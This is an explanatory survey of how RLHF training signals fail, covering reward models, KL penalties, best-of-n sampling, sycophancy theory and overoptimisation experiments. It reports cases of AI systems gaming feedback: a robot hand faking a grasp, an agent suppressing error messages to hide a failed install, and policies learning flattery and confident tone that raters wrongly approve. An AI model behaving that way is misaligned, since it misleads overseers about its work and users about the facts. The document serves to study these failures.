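# Reward-model exploitation and rater exploitation in learning from human feedback

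## How human feedback becomes a reward, and the two places it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. For example, no one has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026), a textbook, describes two other stages, which are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Developers use RLHF mostly for qualities that no program can check, especially style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

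Two substitutions make the method practical. The developer wants good answers, but asks raters (people who judge the outputs) which answers look good. Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer produced in training, so the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. Its scores are then used as the reward for training the language model, called the policy. The policy may score well with answers that raters would reject, which is reward-model exploitation, or with answers that raters wrongly approve, which is rater exploitation. The two look alike on a training chart, because in both the score rises and quality does not. Lambert treats it as an open research question which training errors produce familiar chatbot faults such as empty hedging, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting).

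### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. A single ranking of nine outputs provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

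Rankings have an advantage over marks out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who scaled the method up to modern neural networks, found that people compare more consistently than they score. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, so something has to turn comparisons into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every output a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at

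P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. If outputs A and B have equal reward scores, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(preferred output beats rejected output) over all recorded pairs.

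The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change the result, so a raw reward of 3.7 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

Raters also disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a separate test reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group about 70% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random error adds noise to the scores without biasing them towards any kind of answer, and it averages out with more data. But the formula has no term for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so the fitted network learns it as a preference like any other.

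### Optimising against the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, note that language models trained without any restraint often drift into nonsense that scores well. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from the starting model:

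reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives that answer, π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gives it, and β the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely write. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026.

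The KL penalty probably guards better against reward-model exploitation than against rater exploitation. Gibberish is very improbable under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty, while a fluent, confident, wrong answer may be quite probable and so incur only a small one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

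Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. The resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Both methods can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while quality stays flat or falls.

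### Three rewards and one subtraction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give names to the three quantities in play. True quality, R*, is what the developer really wants, for example that a program works. Human approval, R-human, is what raters say about an output under ordinary conditions, often alone and short of time. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy is optimised for. The whole error of the training signal then splits in two:

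R-train − R* = (R-train − R-human) + (R-human − R*).

The first bracket is reward-model error, or how much the network overstates what raters would say. The second is rater error, or how much raters overstate the quality. The equation holds because R-human cancels, but all three quantities must be on the same scale, and a raw reward score has no fixed zero. One remedy is to convert the score into a predicted approval rate, the percentage of answers that raters would accept if the reward model were right.

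Take an invented case on that scale.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval (R-train) | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Actual approval (R-human) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Correctness (R*) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The reward model predicts that rater approval has risen 30 points, to 80%. Reward-model error accounts for 18 of those points, since raters actually approve 62% of the answers. Rater error accounts for the other 12, since raters approve more answers than before although no more of them are correct.

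How much of this a developer notices depends on what they measure. The training score alone shows 30 points of progress. If the developer brings in fresh raters, they will find that 18 of those points reflect no real improvement, and may well conclude that the remaining 12 are sound. Finding the rest of the error requires a check on correctness that doesn't rely on the same hurried judgement. Casper and colleagues observe more generally that developers usually test a reward model by asking people to judge the policy it produced, so the test misses the same errors as the training.

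Such an independent check is expensive and sometimes unavailable. Wen and colleagues use experts with no time limit, or a full set of tests for a program. But in a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, cited in the Casper survey, people missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries even with unlimited time. In practice, R* is therefore often a better measurement rather than the truth itself.

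Different patterns of rater error can also produce the same averages. Suppose that 50 of every 100 answers are correct and raters approve 62. They could be accepting all 50 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, or 40 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is 24% in the first case and 44% in the second. Either the raters' error or the reward model's error can also be negative. Raters who distrust correct but unfamiliar answers push R-human below R*, and if the reward model happens to overrate the same answers, the two errors cancel and the total error looks small.

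### Two early cases

Both failures occurred in the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind project that Christiano and colleagues describe. People trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by comparing video clips one or two seconds long.

The reward-model failure occurred in Pong. As a test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program labeled them using the game's true reward, so there was no rater error. The fitted reward model still captured only part of the goal. In some runs the player learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up endless volleys, repeating the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training so that the reward model keeps up with changes in the player's behavior.

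OpenAI's 2017 post announcing the project, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the rater failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the picture and approved. This could have happened even if the reward model predicted their approval perfectly, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the behavior. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The post offers a single animation and no numbers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Training could produce this behavior without any intent to deceive, because hand positions that happened to look right earned reward and so became more common.

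In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth, which let them measure reward-model error precisely. Under "Limitations" they name another source of overoptimisation that their setting leaves out, a "mismatch between the ground truth labels and the actual human intent". Their example is the robot hand, where labellers chose what only appeared to match their intent. In the terms used here, they set R-human equal to R* and studied the remaining error.

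### How a policy exploits raters who never see its answers

People watched clips of the robot hand while it was training, but a language model usually gets feedback only from the reward model between rounds of labelling. It can still come to exploit raters, probably most often through an inherited bias, a flaw in the raters' judgement that the reward model has learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues give the example of rhetoric. If people fall for a rhetorical argument, their labels favour it, and so does a reward model fitted to those labels. A policy trained to raise that model's scores will end up persuading people it has never encountered.

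Suppose that a confident tone raises raters' approval by 10 points whether or not the answer is right, and that the reward model predicts this effect exactly. When the policy learns to sound confident, predicted and actual approval both rise by 10 points and correctness doesn't change. The subtraction then assigns the entire error to the raters, even though the policy was optimised only against the reward model. Now suppose that the reward model overestimates the effect and adds 25 points for confidence. Then 10 points are still rater error and 15 are reward-model error, though both come from the same confident tone. Gao and colleagues describe how such an overestimate could arise with length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

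An inherited bias therefore belongs to both categories, because the policy exploits people by exploiting the reward model. A more accurate reward model removes the exaggerated 15 points but keeps the 10, because it reproduces the raters' judgement, including the flaw. Teaching the raters to see through confidence helps only after the developer collects new labels and fits the reward model again. The survey by Casper and colleagues also covers the issue in two places, listing "humans can be misled" among the problems of feedback and returning to the difference between approval and benefit among the problems of the reward model.

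Some tricks that work on a reward model don't work on people. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting people is harder, because the policy receives only the reward model's scores and must find a trick that generalises beyond them. They also consider it more harmful, because people can reject a bad answer only if they recognise it. A later section covers their disputed experiment on whether ordinary training produces tricks that work on people.

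Repeated rounds of labelling can teach a policy to exploit raters more directly. In the cycle Ouyang and colleagues describe, raters compare outputs from the current best policy, the developer fits a new reward model to the enlarged data, and training resumes. This approach fixed the problem in Pong. If the policy has found a kind of answer that the reward model overrates and people dislike, the next raters mark it down. But they mark up answers that fool them, so relabelling removes reward-model errors and leaves rater errors in place. The cycle may also narrow what raters see. Casper and colleagues note that features with overestimated rewards become steadily more common in the data while underrated ones disappear, and that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing the alternatives.

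The most direct route is to train on users' own reactions instead of hiring raters. These reactions can be ratings or behaviour, such as asking for another answer, closing the tab or writing an angry reply. The user who judges the answer has no instructions to check facts, and may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

### When the rater is another model

Many developers now let an AI system do part of the judging. According to Lambert, a single human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, while one by a leading model costs less than a cent. He calls AI feedback a default method but says it has not completely replaced human data. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but much bias. "Little bias" can only mean less than AI labels have, since a flaw that most raters share is a bias by definition.

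If an AI judge supplies the comparisons and the developer fits a reward model to them, the subtraction gains a step:

R-train − R* = (R-train − R-judge) + (R-judge − R-human) + (R-human − R*).

The policy can exploit the reward model's errors about the judge, the judge's disagreements with people, or weaknesses the judge shares with people. If the judge scores the policy's answers directly, R-train and R-judge are the same and the first bracket disappears. An answer that fools the judge may also fool a human reader, or it may look absurd to one, in which case it resembles reward-model exploitation.

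*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that closely parallel this two-part split. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions, and an AI judge marked each answer against a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. They first tested whether the judge applied the rubric properly, using a panel of three stronger models as the reference. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited points that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. They then tested whether the rubric itself was a good standard, and found that the stronger judge did not fix its faults. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training and found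 the newer answers less correct and less concise. The reference judges were all AI systems, so the result does not measure human error, but it has the same structure as the human case, because a more faithful scorer narrowed the gap between the score and the standard without removing the standard's faults.

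## What the theory says about biased raters and imperfect reward models

Splitting the total error between the reward model and the raters shows, after the fact, where score and quality diverged, but it doesn't predict which behaviors training will strengthen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives such a prediction for one behavior, agreeing with a user who is wrong, by working back from the trained policy to the raters' choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge sensibly but see only part of what the system did.

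### When optimisation strengthens a habit

Training with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution. Write t for 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty, so that a larger t means stronger optimisation. The policy that best trades reward against distance from the starting model is

π_t(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(t · r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this ideal form, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so high-scoring answers become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Training adds no answers that the starting model couldn't already give.

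Let g equal 1 for answers that show some habit and 0 for all others. The change in how often the habit appears is then exactly

(frequency after training) − (frequency before) = Cov(g, exp(t · r)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Training therefore strengthens a habit exactly when answers that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, exp(t · r). This is the first theorem in the paper, and it holds for any habit, including padding or hedging, whatever the reason the reward favours it.

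Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and that agreeing answers score 1 while correcting answers score 0. At t = 1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 2.7, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would have risen to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident enough of the facts to ignore the user's opinion, training has almost no agreement with mistakes to amplify.

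When optimisation is weak, exp(t · r) is close to 1 + t · r, and the formula reduces to

change ≈ t · p · (1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers),

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. The direction of the change then depends only on the gap between the two mean rewards.

Strong optimisation is less predictable, because a few extreme scores can outweigh the means. Suppose half the answers agree and score 1, while 99% of the correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 5. The mean score is 1 for agreement and 0.05 for correction, and at t = 0.5 the share of agreeing answers rises to 60%. At t = 2 it falls to about 3%, because the few correcting answers that score 5 now dominate. The reverse can also happen, when a few high-scoring agreeing answers make agreement more common even though correction scores higher on average. Such outliers may well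 be reward-model errors. The gap between the means is probably a better guide to light training than to heavy training.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. It weights each answer by its rank (the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher) raised to the power n − 1. A larger n therefore more strongly favours whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers. This rule describes the sampling procedure exactly, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning assumes that training reaches its ideal solution.

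### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues next assume an ideal reward model, trained on unlimited comparisons and able to give any answer any score. They ask what raters' choices must look like for such a model to favour agreement. Only mixed pairs matter, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers does not show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

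Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The bias statistic B is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds

log[P / (1 − P)].

The log-odds are 0 for an even split and about 0.4 for a 60% preference for agreement. In the Bradley-Terry formula, log-odds are differences in score, so if the raters' choices fit that formula, the ideal reward model reproduces these differences and the mean reward gap equals B. On average, the reward favours agreement when B is positive and correction when B is negative.

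B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that raters choose 90% of agreeing answers over a typical correction 60% of the time, but find the other 10% so fawning that they choose them only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But B is about −0.1, because a near-certain loss has large negative log-odds, so the ideal reward model would score corrections higher on average.

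The labels also contain a serious rater error when B is zero, even though weak optimisation at that point doesn't make the policy more sycophantic. On prompts that contain a false belief, a well-informed rater who cared about accuracy would choose the correction most of the time, and B would be well below zero. Raters with B = 0 are indifferent between confirming the mistake and correcting it.

The statistic also does not measure motive. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long or distressing labelling work may shift what raters reward, a cause unrelated to the user's beliefs. If working conditions push most raters the same way, collecting more labels will not average out the shift, even when the raters work independently. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

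### Both failures in one inequality

Real reward models don't match raters perfectly. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer and the probability that the reward model predicts. Suppose too that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, so that no choice is close to certain. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

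Here B is the raters' bias and ε is the reward model's misfit to the raters, so the bound includes both sources of failure. Dividing by δ(1 − δ) converts an error in probability into an error in score. One percentage point of probability changes the log-odds by about 0.04 near an even split, but by about 0.11 at 10% or 90%. The bound uses the highest conversion rate in the range.

If B = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, then δ(1 − δ) = 0.09. With ε = 0.02, the misfit can move the gap by at most 0.02 / 0.09 = 0.22, so the gap is at least 0.18 and the reward is certain to reflect the raters' bias. With ε = 0.05, an average misfit of five percentage points, the misfit can move the gap by 0.56 and the lower bound falls to −0.16. The guarantee no longer holds, and the reward might favour either agreement or correction.

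The bound is conservative. If all the probabilities lay between 30% and 70%, the same misfit of 0.05 could move the gap by at most 0.24, and raters with B = 0.4 would again be certain to produce a reward that favours agreement. Even when ε is low, many predictions of individual choices can be wrong, because raters disagree with each other and ε compares only probabilities.

Shapira and colleagues state the result for an ideally fitted reward model, where the only misfit comes from preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent. Their proof doesn't use that assumption, so ε can also represent error from too little data or too small a network. The proof also gives an upper bound on the gap, B + ε / [δ(1 − δ)]. If raters lean slightly towards correction, with B = −0.1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the gap can be as high as 0.46. Training on that reward would then teach the policy to agree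 with mistakes that the raters, on balance, wanted it to correct, which is reward-model exploitation.

Even with unlimited data, a reward model can favour agreement with the user when the raters lean towards correction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, of which a and b agree with the user and c and d correct them. The raters' preferences run in a circle, since they choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce a circle, so the best-fitting reward model has to compromise. The raters' lean, B, is 0.32 in favour of agreement, yet the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. Swapping the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" reverses both signs, so the raters lean towards correction and the best-fitting reward model favours agreement.

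### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement, using factual questions from a sycophancy test set that Sharma and colleagues published in 2024. Each prompt puts some pressure on the model. In one version, the user asks a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and then suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure.

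The team generated 128 answers to each prompt, half under an instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The correcting answers had the higher mean score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. This proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

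The team then used best-of-n sampling with a separate language model. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. A published version of the same language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version from before that training.

The best-of-n result confirms less than it seems to, because if a reward model scores agreeing answers higher, picking the highest-scoring answers will almost inevitably select more of them. The result does show that a gap measured on answers written to order carries over to answers that another model gives naturally, which the team could not have assumed. The comparison with the reinforcement-learning version is weaker evidence, because the team used existing models for both versions and did not report whether the reward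 used in that training favoured agreement.

The 30–40% figure also has weaknesses. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive style. They did not control for length. Some prompts also contain no factual mistake. One of the three examples they drew at random is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

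### Does sycophancy come from the preferences?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. They say this supports replacing human judgements with written rules or supervision by other models. The conclusion may be right, but their evidence doesn't establish it.

The theory cannot establish it because it assumes an ideal reward model, with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. This assumption rules out nearly every way reward modelling could go wrong, so any remaining bias has to come from the preferences or from the formula's inability to represent them. The paper acknowledges that limited data and limited networks could change the predicted effects.

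The experiment cannot establish it either, because the team measured the rewards but did not examine the labels behind them. A positive gap on a given prompt could mean that raters preferred agreement, or that they preferred correction and the reward model got their preference wrong. To distinguish these, someone would have to show raters the same pairs of answers, calculate B, and compare it with the reward gap. The paper's best evidence that the raters are responsible is that three quite different reward models tilted toward agreement on a similar share of prompts, which random misfit would not obviously produce. But the three models could also share an error, such as overrating confident prose.

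Other work supports both sides. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) catalogues many known flaws in reward models, such as rewarding overconfidence, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. It also cites experiments in which imitation training on warm conversations, with no preference optimisation, made five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more. Some sycophancy can therefore arise without biased comparisons or a reward model, which is a problem for any account that attributes all of it to raters.

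The theory suggests two possible sources of biased comparisons. Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if they know it is wrong, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled labelling and conjecture, but have not tested, that it produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent raters.

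The effect could be large. Suppose that 20% of people hold a false belief. Those who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If the believers both ask the question and label the answers, B is about +1.4. If a random sample of the population labels them, the agreeing answer wins only 40% of comparisons and B is about −0.4. The prompts and answers are the same, but an ideal reward model would favour agreement in the first case and correction in the second. Ratings from ordinary users are almost always author-coupled, because users rate answers to their own questions.

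A real difference between the two groups would leave some doubt about its cause, since people may enjoy being agreed with more than they enjoy seeing strangers agreed with. Independent raters also help little with misconceptions that most people share.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model raters as sensible people with incomplete information, and don't need to assume that they like agreement. A rater sees a log or a video, forms beliefs about what might have produced it, and judges the run by its expected value under those beliefs. Choices between two runs then follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

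Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, which Lang and colleagues call a naive application of the method. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the learned reward equals each run's apparent value, up to a constant. The policy that maximises this reward is therefore the one that looks best to the rater. In the previous section's terms, R-train equals R-human, and all the remaining error is the difference between R-human and R*.

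They measure that error in two parts:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value),

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value).

Averaged over a policy's runs, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases overestimation and looks better to the rater, and overjustification if it reduces underestimation but achieves less because it spends effort or takes risks to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they have worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

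Their main theorem is that when the policy that looks best is not the best policy, the policy RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is that the selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value exceeds its true value by a larger margin than the best policy's does. That margin is overestimation minus underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises (deceptive inflation) or underestimation falls (overjustification).

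"Deceptive" in this sense requires no intention, so the simulated robot hand would qualify.

### The software-installation example

Lang and colleagues illustrate both problems with an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts another point.

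The rater sees only the log. If the agent suppresses errors and the CUDA installation fails, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. The rater has to guess which happened. The table gives each policy's value for two combinations of the chance that CUDA installs successfully and how strongly the rater suspects a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers.

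| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With an even chance of success, the best policy is to install CUDA with normal logging, which is worth 3.5. Suppressing errors is worth only 3.0 but appears to the rater to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. Suppression looks better because the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a result worth 1 or one worth −5, for an average of −2, whereas the rater knows from an error message that the result is worth −4.

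The rater in this case is already suspicious and believes there is a 50% chance that a failure occurred when the log shows no error. Suppressing errors remains advantageous until the rater puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83%.

Greater suspicion creates the opposite problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect its 1 point. But a rater with 90% suspicion thinks the short log probably hides a failure and values it at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an attempt with normal logging, worth −2.5, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a short log. This is overjustification, as the agent gives up 3.5 points of real value to show that it isn't hiding anything.

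The example also shows how a positive B can arise without any bias towards agreement. If one point equals one unit of log-odds, the rater with 50% suspicion prefers a hidden failure to one the agent reports by 2 points, or about 88% of the time. A rater who saw everything would prefer the reported failure by 1 point, or about 73% of the time. A reward model that learned the first rater's choices perfectly would therefore rank the two failures in the wrong order.

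Lang and colleagues checked the example in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of an artificial rater and calculated the best policy under that model. The policy switched from suppressing errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicts. This confirms the algebra in a world with only seven states, but it is not evidence of how often language models behave this way.

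### What a perfect reward model would leave in place

The failure in this example persists even with a perfect reward model and unlimited data, when ε in the inequality is zero. Lang and colleagues extend their argument to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same policies remain optimal.

Knowing exactly what raters believe would help in some cases, because a developer could then treat approval of a silent log as approval of what the rater thought had happened. This correction found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still switched off error messages. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the developer cannot tell from the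 rater's choices how much they value each kind of success. A reward function that places a huge value on success with error messages off fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

The theory makes strong assumptions, including that raters' beliefs don't change when the policy does. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would be equal on average and the problem would disappear. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would recognise every silent log as a failure. Real raters probably fall in between. They may grow suspicious after being fooled, but the case with 90% suspicion shows that suspicious raters can also penalise honest restraint.

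A rater may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to such cases. They describe outputs by features, such as correctness, and separate the features an output has from those the rater believes it has. The rater rewards the believed features, so a proof that only seems correct gets the same reward as one that is correct. The extended theory therefore covers raters with limited skill or time as well as those with a restricted view.

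Both versions concern what raters believe about the output in front of them. *RLHS* (2025) adds that people may also misjudge what will happen after they act on an answer. A user can fully understand a recommendation, approve of it, and find out only later that it was bad advice.

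## Experiments that isolate errors of the reward model

The theory describes what ideal optimisation would do, but how soon a real reward model fails has to be measured. Measuring this with human raters is expensive, because detecting a small change in quality takes many judgements at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the raters with a second, larger reward model, and most later work has followed their design.

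### A reward model that plays the rater

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao's team used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no random error. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

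The proxy is deliberately much smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture, and a small proxy has the same difficulty capturing the gold model's preferences.

The gold score serves as both R-human and R*, so the design rules out rater exploitation. If the policy learned a confident tone that the gold model overrates, the higher gold score would count as a real improvement.

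### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had given a reason for using the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When the policy changes slightly, the reward changes in proportion to the size of that change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the size, so reward should rise roughly linearly with d early in training.

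The gold score rose and then fell, and a two-parameter curve fitted each method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a score of zero, and one unit of score is one standard deviation of the gold scores. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is the rate at which that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. The parameters play similar roles for reinforcement learning, but their values can't be compared between the two methods. The reinforcement-learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds close to the start.

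The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The table compares this invented case with a better reward model, for which β = 0.20.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.20 |
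|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With the weaker reward model, choosing from 24 million answers is no better than taking the first one. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The best-of-n formula also predicted new results well. The team chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

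Gao and colleagues interpret the two parameters as signs of two different faults. One is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, picking the highest proxy score partly means picking lucky errors. When both parts follow a bell curve, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

When the noise variance is one third of the gold variance, three quarters of the gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers α relative to the proxy's own slope, but it can never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding.

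### Reward-model size, data and policy size

To test the effect of reward-model size, the team fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early gain but let the policy move further from its starting point before quality declined.

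More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons resist optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy comes from more parameters or more data.

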